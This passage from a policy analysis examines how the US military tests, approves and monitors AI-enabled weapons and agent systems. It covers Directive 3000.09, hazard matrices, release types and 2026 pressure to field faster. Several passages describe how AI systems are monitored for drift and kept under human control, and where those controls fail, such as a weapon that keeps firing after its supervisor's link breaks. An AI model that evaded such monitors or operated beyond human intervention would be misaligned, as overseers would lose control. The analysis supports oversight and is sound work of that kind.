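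Richard and colleagues suggest a way to monitor systems that accumulate memory. The navy would keep a frozen copy of the system as tested, regularly run it on a sample of live inputs, and compare its answers with those of the system at sea. Suppose each daily sample contains 200 independent inputs, and testers have found that the two copies normally disagree on 4 percent of them, or eight a day. If the navy set the trigger at 16 or more disagreements, ordinary variation would set it off on about 0.7 percent of days, or roughly once every five months. If the true rate tripled to 12 percent, the trigger would go off on 97 percent of days.

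A disagreement doesn't show which copy is right. The system at sea may have learned something useful, so the navy would have to investigate before deciding whether to withdraw it. The navy should also keep the original copy for comparison, because if it replaced the copy every month, the system could get steadily worse without ever differing much from the latest copy. Suspending the system is realistic only if the crew can still maintain the map without it.

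Setting the trigger in advance matters because, after a few months, officers may depend on the system and explain away a bad week. Researchers write exclusion rules before a trial for the same reason.

### The American retesting rule

American policy already requires some retesting when weapons change. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, requires appropriate testing of any change made after initial operational testing, to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Each "new or revised operating state" (a mode such as searching, tracking or firing) also needs additional testing at the direction of the operational test office. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

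The Congressional Research Service summarizes the rule more simply, saying that a weapon must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The directive's section on testing doesn't mention machine learning, and applying the rule to a learning system is not straightforward. Retraining the gun's classifier creates no new mode, but it changes which objects make the gun switch from tracking to firing. The general requirement to test changes would cover this, although officials would have to decide how much testing is "appropriate". A memory that grows during use is harder to classify, because no engineer has made a change.

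The directive's monitoring requirement is more useful for that case. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, explains in *NOTEWORTHY* that this requirement was new in the 2023 version and addresses AI systems' tendency to fail when conditions change. But the testing section sets no expiry date and no level of performance at which a unit must stop using the weapon.

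There is also a good argument against retesting everything in full. Because enemies adapt, the directive requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. If an enemy changes its drones every month and each retest takes four months, the gun will always be out of date.

### When a supplier updates the model

Suppose the naval system relies on a language model that a company updates every few weeks. The navy will never finish testing if it treats every update as a new system. But if it retests only when the company announces a new version, it will miss other changes that can matter as much, such as new standing instructions, a new tool or a different database. The company's labels are also unreliable, since an update it calls "minor" can change the behavior on which the navy's approval depends.

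Richard and colleagues point to a method American regulators use for medical devices, in which they approve a limited range of changes in advance. The navy could let the supplier correct place names after an automatic rerun of a fixed set of tests, but require a new approval for a new underlying model. The rerun should compare individual cases as well as the total, because two versions could each get 190 out of 200 cases right even if only the new one mistakes attack craft for fishing boats.

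New Pentagon software rules should make some changes easier to notice. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the rules connect operational evaluation to the automated process that builds and releases software, and they require an inventory of software components, including third-party ones. The inventory can show that a supplier has replaced a component, but not what an agent has stored in its memory since the last release.

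The Pentagon's counter-drone guidance uses a different threshold. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This rule makes sense when a second base receives an identical gun for the same job, but it is less helpful after a model is retrained, because officials may need to test the new model to learn whether it creates a new risk.

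### What Agent Network's tests would have to include

The Department of War announced Agent Network, an AI system for battle management and targeting, in June 2026. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and the system builds on technology from Palantir and Lumbra. The announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but gives no test criteria. It also promises options for commanders "within seconds" and delivery on "aggressive timelines".

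The retesting rule covers only weapons, so it may not apply to Agent Network, and the operational test office's manual on AI does not yet cover agentic systems. The meaning of "rigorous" may therefore depend largely on the program itself.

A serious test would start with a separate claim for each command, because agents that have worked with Pacific intelligence for six months may behave differently from agents in Europe. Testers would present the same intelligence many times and count how often the agents' options change. They would also check which options the agents left out, since a commander can't choose an option that never appears. They would plant errors, such as a hospital that one database lists as a warehouse, and see whether they spread from agent to agent. These tests would have to use the complete network, because each company's software could pass on its own even if the network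 fails. They should also include commanders working at realistic speed, to measure how often they catch the planted errors.

Each result would then need an expiry condition, an owner, monitoring and a trigger for suspending use. Finding an owner for every agent could be difficult. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), an unnamed defense intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network is enthusiastic about letting people across the department "build their own agents", but acknowledges that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. If the department doesn't know which agents its staff are using, it can't know which test results have expired.

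## Who may approve a system with known hazards

The counter-drone gun can still be fielded if it misses its 90 percent requirement or mistakes friendly drones for hostile ones at dusk. Under American rules, a failed or incomplete test usually goes to an official who may accept the residual risk, and the higher the estimated risk, the more senior that official must be. Most faults end with an official signing to accept the risk, but a weapon can be stopped if military lawyers find it unlawful or the officials who conduct a senior review refuse it.

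### Severity, probability and rank

American programs describe hazards using MIL-STD-882E, the system-safety standard that the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. The department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to follow this edition. Engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, estimate each risk, reduce it and verify the reduction. An official should accept the remaining risk only after these steps are complete.

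The estimate has two parts, severity and probability. Severity is catastrophic if the accident could kill someone, totally disable them or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if the accident could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work, and negligible below that. Probability is usually the chance of the accident over one item's whole service life. The standard combines the two in a matrix, shown here with its suggested numerical ranges.

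| Chance over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.0001% to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 0.0001%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

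Under Pentagon acquisition rules, the level of risk determines who must sign to accept it. The service's acquisition executive, a senior civilian, signs for high risks. A program executive officer, whose role the new portfolio acquisition executives are taking over, signs for serious risks, and the program manager signs for medium and low ones. A representative of the future users must also formally agree, but only to high and serious risks. The program needs these signatures before it exposes anyone to the hazard, including soldiers in a trial.

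### How one hazard moves down the matrix

Suppose friendly drones pass the gun 10,000 times during its service life, and it fires at them on one pass in 1,000, or about ten times. If each burst has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone on the ground, the chance of a death over the gun's life is about 0.5 percent. The hazard is catastrophic because it could kill someone, and its probability counts as occasional, so the risk is high and the Army's acquisition executive has to approve it.

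The program office now forbids friendly flights at dusk, when most of the mistakes happen, and the ban cuts wrong firings from ten to one. The chance of a death falls to 0.05 percent. The probability is then classed as remote and the risk as serious, so the program executive officer can accept it. The reduction depends on units obeying the rule. The standard ranks a redesign, a safety device or a warning signal above such a rule because people forget procedures.

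The office could also reach 0.05 percent without changing the gun or its use. An analyst might argue that few people stand outdoors near the base, and lower the estimated chance that a burst kills someone from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. The revision may be correct, but clean passes in a trial don't test it, because they show only how often the gun fires at friendly drones, not where the bullets land. The rank required to approve the gun may therefore depend on the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

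The office can also change the severity rating. If it decides that the worst credible result of a falling bullet is permanent injury rather than death, the severity drops to critical and, with a remote probability, the risk drops to medium. The program manager, who has to deliver the gun on time, can then accept the risk without the users' representative's agreement. Or the office might record the accident as "loss of a friendly drone". If the drone costs $50,000, the severity is negligible and the risk can never be more than medium, however often the accident happens.

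An office can also lower a hazard's rating by splitting it. If it divides a 0.5 percent risk equally among ten causes, such as dusk, rain and crossing drones, it gets ten hazards of 0.05 percent each. Each is rated serious rather than high, although the total danger to a soldier is the same. Reviewers can prevent this by adding up the risks from all causes that lead to the same death.

The risk of a death also grows with the number of guns. If the Army buys 500 guns and each has an independent 0.05 percent chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death is about 22 percent. The standard describes a "remote" hazard as unlikely for a single item but reasonably to be expected somewhere in a fleet. A signer who sees only the word "remote" could easily miss the risk across the fleet.

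Any of these changes may be honest, since early estimates are often too pessimistic and engineers should correct them. But a record of each reclassification, with its evidence and the name of the person who proposed it, would let the signer tell whether the gun had become safer or only the estimate had changed.

### Software and the soldier's stop switch

The standard treats software separately because engineers can't estimate its failure rate from historical data, as they can for a bearing. Instead, they assess how much control the software has over the dangerous part of the system. Control is "autonomous" if nothing can reliably catch a mistake in time, and "semi-autonomous" if an independent safeguard has time to act. Software has less control if a person must complete each command, with independent safeguards as backup, and less still if it only supplies information.

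The safety standard's terms differ from those in Directive 3000.09. A gun that picks its own targets while a soldier watches is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but its software might count as semi-autonomous under the safety standard if the soldier or another safeguard can stop a wrong shot in time.

How much safety work a program must do depends on how much control the software has and how severe the hazard is. Where a mistake could kill, the program must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code of both autonomous and semi-autonomous software, and test its safety in depth. If a soldier has to complete each command, the program may leave out the code analysis. The gun therefore needs less analysis in the mode where a soldier approves every target, which makes sense only if the soldier actually checks each one.

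A program that skips part of the most thorough safety work must record the omission as a high risk. The program manager then either pays for the missing work or asks the acquisition executive to accept the risk. If a soldier completes the software's commands, the same omission gets the lower rating of serious. The program can therefore ask an official to accept the risk of an incomplete test, just as it can for a failed one.

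The standard fits machine learning poorly. An engineer who reads the code of the gun's classifier will learn little about how it behaves at dusk, because that behavior comes from numbers the model learned from images. A program's engineers could complete every required analysis and still miss the fault.

### Full, conditional and urgent release

Even after accepting a hazard, the Army needs a materiel release before it can issue the gun to a unit. Portfolio acquisition executives now approve these releases. Army Regulation 770-3 distinguishes three kinds, each with different requirements for the commander who receives the equipment.

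A full release means the program has met all the requirements. The commander gets a gun with manuals, spare parts and training, and doesn't have to accept any shortcomings beyond the residual risk that acquisition officials have already accepted.

A conditional release leaves at least one requirement open. The program lists each shortcoming, the related restrictions, and a plan to fix it by a set date. The receiving command agrees in writing to take the equipment on those terms. For the gun, the condition might be that soldiers approve every target at dusk until a retrained classifier passes its tests in October. The commander then accepts the fault and must also keep a trained soldier at the screen every evening.

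An urgent release meets an operational need that Army headquarters has confirmed. The receiving command accepts the known limitations to get the equipment sooner, and there may be less evidence about any others. For example, a gun may have been fired only on a desert range, or only the contractor may be able to repair it. The release covers only that need and doesn't certify the gun for the whole Army.

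A commander can plan around a known weakness, such as poor performance at dusk, but not around a fault that nobody has looked for. Commanders therefore have to take more on trust with an urgent release than with a conditional one, even if the urgent release lists fewer known faults. Commanders also change jobs every few years, so if the October repair is delayed, a successor may inherit conditions they never agreed to. The release should require any new commander to sign it too.

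### The testing duties in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 sets extra requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its testing requirements apply regardless of how the Pentagon buys the weapon or whether the operational test office oversees it. Testers must use realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behavior. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. A prototype used in operations must also meet these rules, because any operational use, unlike tests, exercises and experiments, counts as fielding.

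The directive sets no pass mark for tests, but requires them to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected and that its designers have minimized failures. But the Department of Defense defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. It says this does not mean pursuing the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

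The advocacy group Human Rights Watch, in a review of the directive with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that requiring "sufficient confidence" is weaker than the 2012 requirement that procedures "ensure" weapons were robust. The criticism is fair, but no finite test could ensure that a weapon will never fail. The more serious weakness is that the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, so two officials could read the same results and disagree.

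### Weapons that need no senior review

The hypothetical gun probably needs no senior review if it defends a staffed base. The directive exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment, not people, and defend such a base against very fast or very numerous attacks. A night raid by small drones would be such an attack. The gun would still need tests, a legal review and the ordinary approvals, and its program would have to document why the exemption applied, once before formal development and again before fielding.

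The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let the operator intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, so whether a soldier "supervises" the gun depends on whether the soldier can use the stop switch in time. If the gun fires within half a second of detecting a drone and the soldier needs two seconds to react, the soldier cannot prevent the first wrong burst. The program would then have to argue that one burst is acceptable damage, which is plausible on an empty range but not beside a runway.

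Three other groups are exempt: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming it. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive exempted supervised weapons only when they were used to defend staffed bases or for the onboard defense of crewed platforms.

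The 2023 version also extended the exemption to networked defenses located away from the base they protect. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* concludes that such a weapon may keep firing if the network fails and its remote supervisor can no longer see what is happening. The directive requires that the weapon be *designed* to allow intervention but doesn't specify what should happen when the link breaks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the outlet that in enemy territory almost any attack could count as "defending" a robot.

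The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. It gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission themselves. An operator still decides whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

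A semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a formation of tanks. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent after tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area and attack the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the swarm selected the targets, and so whether the weapon should have had a senior review.

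Commanders may not change the classification themselves. Under the directive, they need specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way its exemption doesn't cover. A base commander who wanted to set the gun to fire at people climbing the fence would first need the senior officials' approval, however urgent the threat seemed, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the review.

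### The two senior reviews

A weapon outside the exemptions goes through both reviews. Three officials must agree each time, so any one of them can stop it.

| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and research; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
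| Human judgment | The design leaves room for it | Demonstrations show that commanders and operators can exercise it |
| Failures | The design minimizes them and accounts for risks to bystanders | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess performance and show that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
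| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

Reviewing a weapon before development is useful because officials can still change the design cheaply. If they decide a soldier needs four seconds to stop a gun from firing, engineers can build in the delay. Once the Army has bought 500 guns, the same change may mean rebuilding them all.

To approve a weapon for fielding, the three officials must verify that tests assess its reliability under realistic conditions, to a standard that fits the consequences of a mistake. The directive sets no minimum reliability, so the officials could approve a gun with a poor score if they considered the risk acceptable.

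The approving officials are supported by a working group that includes lawyers, the Pentagon's AI office, the Joint Staff and the operational test office. All its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel. The operational test office can therefore warn about weak evidence, but it has no vote. The military service that wants the weapon submits the request for review, and the working group advises on whether a review is necessary if someone asks. Human Rights Watch finds it unclear who decides whether a review is necessary. A service that wrongly believes its weapon is exempt might never ask the working group.

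A new version of an approved system needs two new reviews if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. A retrained classifier could therefore need new reviews even if it counts as a small change under the ordinary retesting rule, but only if someone first decides that the difference is substantial.

When the military need is urgent, any of the under secretaries involved or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive's separate duties to test the weapon, monitor it and leave room for human judgment still apply. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, though the Pentagon must now notify Congress of each one within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

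### Has any weapon gone through a senior review?

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had not yet had to put any weapon through the senior review. Breaking Defense reported the statement in *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), an article about an Army targeting program called ATLAS. The United States already had autonomous weapons at the time, including the Navy's Phalanx and Aegis defenses, which could pick targets and fire, but the directive exempted that kind of defense.

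Breaking Defense later gave two possible explanations for the statement. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for those that did. Under the directive's rules, other explanations also fit. A service may have classified a capable weapon as semi-autonomous, or never asked whether it needed a review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said in 2023 that the directive doesn't cover the early research stage. Some of the most autonomous programs, such as the Air Force's drones that fly alongside crewed jets, were still at that stage then. Program managers may also have avoided reviews by keeping a soldier in the decision.

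Later evidence suggests that reviews have begun. At a technology conference in August 2023, a senior defense official said the process under the new directive had started but the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Pentagon spokespeople repeatedly declined to name any weapon. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

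One official's remark is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether any weapon passed or failed. Secrecy about an individual weapon can be justified because an enemy could exploit its limits. Keeping the yearly number of reviews, refusals and waivers secret is harder to justify, because publishing these totals would reveal little about any weapon and would show whether the officials ever refuse approval.

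### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending. No new version was publicly known by early December 2026, so the 2023 directive remained the latest public text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished an update without publishing it.

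The memorandum gives only broad instructions for the new text. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", and also for rigorous testing and systems that are reliable and controllable. It does not mention the senior reviews, the exemptions or the waiver, so the Pentagon could comply by keeping both reviews and adding staff to speed them up, or by exempting many more weapons. The memorandum also ordered the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. If those methods specify levels of confidence, they could affect the gun more than a change in who approves it.

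NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 but did not publish. In the doctrine, the military foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The doctrine doesn't authorize a weapon today, but it hints at what the Pentagon wants and makes a stricter directive less likely.

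Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has permitted autonomous weapons to operate without a person approving each target, subject to its reviews and exemptions. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise in advance by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. A defense official nonetheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", a phrase that usually means a person approves each target.

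There is a reasonable case for revising the text regularly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that AI policy can go out of date within six months. Horowitz, who led the work on the 2023 version, was fairly relaxed about an update because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. He is probably right that commanders don't want a gun that shoots down their own drones, but they may disagree with testers about how much evidence of reliability to wait for.

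### The case for command discretion

A base commander knows things that a test office cannot, such as how often drones attack, where soldiers sleep and whether friendly aircraft fly at dusk. The commander can also reduce the danger by moving the gun or limiting the hours it operates. A fixed pass mark would not account for any of this, and might keep a gun that scored 86 percent from a base whose only alternative is rifles. Commanders already decide whether to send people on patrols where they may die, so it would be odd not to let them decide whether to use the gun.

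The objection is that the person who signs may neither understand the hazard nor suffer from it. An acquisition executive may see a single cell of the risk matrix, with no indication that the rating rests on a guess about falling bullets. Expert help is scarce. According to KJZZ, the Pentagon division that teaches programs about responsible AI had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Four of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.

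Even a signer who fully understands the harm a system could do may decide differently depending on who would suffer it. In the earlier example, a bad gun would do nine times as much harm as the lack of a good one, so the army should field it only if the chance that it is bad is under 10 percent. If two-thirds of the harm from a bad gun would fall on a neighboring town and the signer ignores that share, the limit rises to 25 percent, as it would if the enemy tripled its attacks. A distant official might make the opposite mistake if he would take the blame for an accident but counts only a third of the harm from drone attacks. He would field the gun only if the chance that it is bad were below about 4 percent.

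Discretion to approve a hazardous system is easiest to defend when the person who signs commands most of the people who would suffer if the system were wrongly fielded or wrongly withheld. A commander at an isolated base comes close to meeting this condition, if the soldiers there know about the fault. A program manager who signs for a medium risk does not, and neither does a commander whose stray bullets would land in a town. Britain tries to address this problem by making named "duty holders" personally responsible for risks to life.

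American rules could come closer without taking the decision away from commanders. They could require the users' representative to agree whenever a hazard can kill, even if the matrix rates it as medium. If a new estimate lowers a hazard's level with no change to the gun or its use, the more senior official could keep the decision until someone independent has checked the estimate. These steps would take time, and current policy favors approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under Hegseth's counter-drone memo, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. An official who approves one should also have to explain, with the same care, which hazard they accepted and who will be near the gun.

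## Pressure to field before testing is finished

Suppose the trial that reveals the counter-drone gun's problem at dusk ends in March, and the repair will take six months. Congress funds the program a year at a time, and its committees work on the next budget in the spring. The program manager has to ask them to pay for 500 guns that can't yet tell friendly drones from hostile ones, while the manager of a rival program that hasn't run its trial can still promise that everything works. The program's funding would have been safer if the trial had been scheduled for the autumn, even though the gun would have had the same fault.

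A program manager can undermine testing without lying about a weapon, by favoring a later trial, an easier one, or a fielding decision that comes before the results. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2000), testimony that drew on hundreds of weapon reviews over 20 years, describes the incentives for such behavior as built into military buying. They encourage officials to start programs too early, exaggerate performance, and understate cost, schedule and risk.

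GAO's *Best Practices* (2000) compares testing in defense programs with testing at commercial firms. The firms found problems earlier because they checked for three levels of product maturity, each at a specific point in development. Defense programs often discovered a serious problem late and then scrambled to fix it, which GAO calls "late-cycle churn". GAO was still finding this pattern in 2025.

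Short postings make it more attractive to field a system early. Suppose a manager will move to another job in a year, and the system has a fault that would take an average of two years in service to cause an accident. If the risk is the same every day, the chance of an accident before the manager leaves is 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39 percent. A six-month delay would certainly go on the manager's record.

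Money already spent adds to the pressure. If the army has spent $400 million on the gun and needs another $50 million to repair and retest it, it has to decide whether a working gun is worth $50 million. But officials who defended the first $400 million will look wasteful if the gun never reaches a unit. The pressure grows when a factory starts production before testing ends, because the army must then repair any fault in every gun already built. GAO found the same problem in American missile defense, a non-AI case. According to a GAO summary republished by DefenceTalk, the cost of flight tests to confirm one system's capability rose from $236 million to about $1 billion.

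A contractor that earns most of its money from production also loses revenue during a six-month repair. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's briefing for defense companies, advises that speed and readiness for the field will matter as much as past performance. Service leaders compete with one another for funds and may have promised the gun to Congress. They also have to consider what the defense secretary wants. Pete Hegseth wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance" in a July 2025 memo that let colonels and Navy captains buy and test drones themselves, according to Fox News.

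### How much delay testing causes

Program offices have long complained that testing makes them late. In April 2011 the Pentagon's operational test office examined 41 major programs that had missed a milestone by at least a year (DOT&E, 2011). Two-thirds had performed poorly in developmental testing, and more than half of those had also performed poorly in operational testing. The Pentagon's acquisition office had ordered its own study of the complaints, based on interviews with senior leaders. DOT&E reported that both studies found that testing does not cause major delays.

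Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, and Michael Gilmore, its chief tester, signed a joint memo about 40 late programs. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) reports that problems discovered during testing had delayed 37 of them. Only seven had delays related to the testing itself, according to Military Periscope (2011). Such delays can arise when a test range is unavailable or instruments fail.

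When DOT&E extended its analysis to 67 late programs, it found that 56 had performance problems in testing and eight had delays in carrying out tests. Only one program, an Army command network called FBCB2, was delayed solely by testing, because the unit involved had deployed. A later review of 115 programs, described in Inside Defense's *Key Issues USAF depot plan LSM design FLRAA program schedule*, also attributed delays to faults in the weapons rather than to the tests that exposed them.

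The test office had an interest in this conclusion, but the acquisition office had the opposite interest and still agreed, which makes the conclusion more credible. A bigger limitation is that these studies covered only programs in trouble, so they don't show how often testing finds a serious fault in an ordinary program, or how much time it adds to one that finishes on schedule. They also cover mostly conventional weapons, which take years to develop. Testing could take up a larger share of the schedule for software that changes every month.

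The studies also don't show whether each repair was worth the wait. If a program spent a year raising the gun's score from 86 to 90 percent, the test office would record a performance problem, while a general whose base faced drone attacks every night might blame the delay on the 90 percent requirement. Both descriptions would be accurate, and the dispute would be about the test criterion.

Finding faults earlier could reduce delays without weakening any criterion. In an annual report, DOT&E listed faults that had appeared in operational testing although developmental testing should have caught them. Cutting tests is a poor remedy for finding faults late, since the faults will then appear in service. During an earlier debate on acquisition reform, GAO advised Congress against most proposals to loosen the testing laws because they addressed "perceived rather than documented problems".

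### The AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth made speed an official measure of success in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network. Each has one accountable leader, reports progress every month and had six months to show users a first version. The Pentagon's AI office must measure how quickly these projects deploy their systems, and it ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. Whether a tool keeps its funding will depend mainly on how much people use it and how it affects missions.

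Hegseth does not order a matching measure of errors, accidents or failed tests. "Mission impact" could include them, but only if the AI office defines it that way. Low usage can also reveal a bad tool, because soldiers may abandon equipment they don't trust. But Hegseth orders a review of funding for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, so a unit might keep using a poor tool to protect its exercise budget.

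The strategy calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and several other activities. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is one of those policies. Without that phrase, "blockers" to testing could mean obstacles that slow testers down, such as a shortage of test ranges. Hegseth used similar wording in a speech a few days later, saying that barriers in test and evaluation now count as "operational risks", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

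A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute, so it can't waive the operational testing that Congress requires. But the Pentagon's manual on testing AI is department policy, so the board could apparently waive the rule that testers keep a separate set of examples hidden from developers. The deputy secretary can already waive the senior reviews of autonomous weapons. The strategy doesn't require the board to explain or publish its waivers, but an official who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.

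Hegseth also wants the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. His claim is plausible for GenAI.mil, which gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots, because a clerk can usually correct a bad draft. It is much less plausible for Agent Network, whose planned uses range from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth offers no evidence that slowness is the greater risk for every system.

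Under another order, the AI office must arrange for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Testers can run thousands of automated trials in that time, but trials with real commanders are slower. At 20 a day, testers would complete 420 in 21 working days. If the system failed none of them, they could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below about one in 140. When the next model arrived, they would have to start again or argue that the old results still held.

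The strategy does support one kind of testing, "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try a system and report back within days. This could expose faults that tests on a range would miss, but a project leader whose rank depends on speed may not want to stop and investigate them.

### The counter-drone memorandum

In a memorandum dated September 28, 2026, Hegseth applied a similar approach to counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must treat any delay in handling requests as an operational risk. Every approval step needs an owner and a deadline, according to ExecutiveGov. If the approving official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary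 information.

Some of this is sensible. A request can wait for months because nobody is responsible for it, and the delay produces no new information about the gun. Officials may also issue interim or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. An interim approval could let a unit use the gun with a soldier approving each target while testers study the fully autonomous mode. The memorandum also provides for shared hazard assessments, so one base could learn about a fault that another has already found.

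The rule on reusing approvals is riskier. If another service or federal agency has already cleared a configuration, a test result or a safeguard, officials must use its documents to speed up approvals for commanders facing the same threat. But two bases can face the same threat in different surroundings, and a stray bullet is more dangerous beside a civilian airport than on a desert range. The department's summary, republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, refers to "relevant" approvals and "comparable" decisions, which gives officials some grounds to object.

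Hegseth issued a corrected copy on November 5. The corrections mainly concern which lawyers coordinate reviews, but Vincent also reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

Published accounts of the memorandum don't describe a duty to explain approvals that matches the duty to explain refusals. Approvals still require paperwork under the ordinary rules on risk acceptance, and interim approvals need supporting tests. The department says that the memorandum doesn't authorize compromises to public safety. But a refusal goes to a task force whose job includes removing barriers, while an approval may stay in the program's files. An official with a borderline request can therefore avoid the task force's scrutiny by approving it.

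The label "risk of inaction" adds to the imbalance because it covers only the danger of refusing and omits the danger that led the official to refuse. Hegseth asks commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. A form that required an estimate of both risks would fit that instruction better.

On February 9, 2026, border officers at Fort Bliss, near El Paso, Texas, fired a laser weapon at metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartel drones. According to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article, Hegseth had approved lending the laser to the border agency, and the officers had not coordinated its use with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of the city's airport. The article doesn't attribute the mistake to AI, and the laser may have worked properly. A test of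 the laser alone would not have shown whether its users could identify a target or warn air traffic controllers.

Federal agencies have since tried to improve coordination, including through an agreement they reached in November (Vincent, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, 2026). In April, before Hegseth's memorandum, the Pentagon's inspector general began examining how the services follow the task force's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems, as announced in *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (Department of War Office of Inspector General, 2026). An outside check is useful because the task force now answers to the Pentagon's unmanned-systems office, which also oversees buying and fielding.

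### The case for speed

A gun that destroys 86 percent of drones could save many lives while engineers work on stopping the other 14 percent. Testers who ask for six more months should count the people who may die in that time, just as they count the people a faulty gun might kill.

The war in Ukraine strengthens the argument for early fielding because both sides keep changing their drones and the ways they jam or shoot them down, so a gun can be out of date before it leaves testing. Some faults also appear only in use, when smoke covers the camera or a tired crew moves the gun in the dark. Units that get the gun early can send engineers images and failure reports from those conditions. Hegseth similarly says that Ukraine shows the need for a system built to adapt, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

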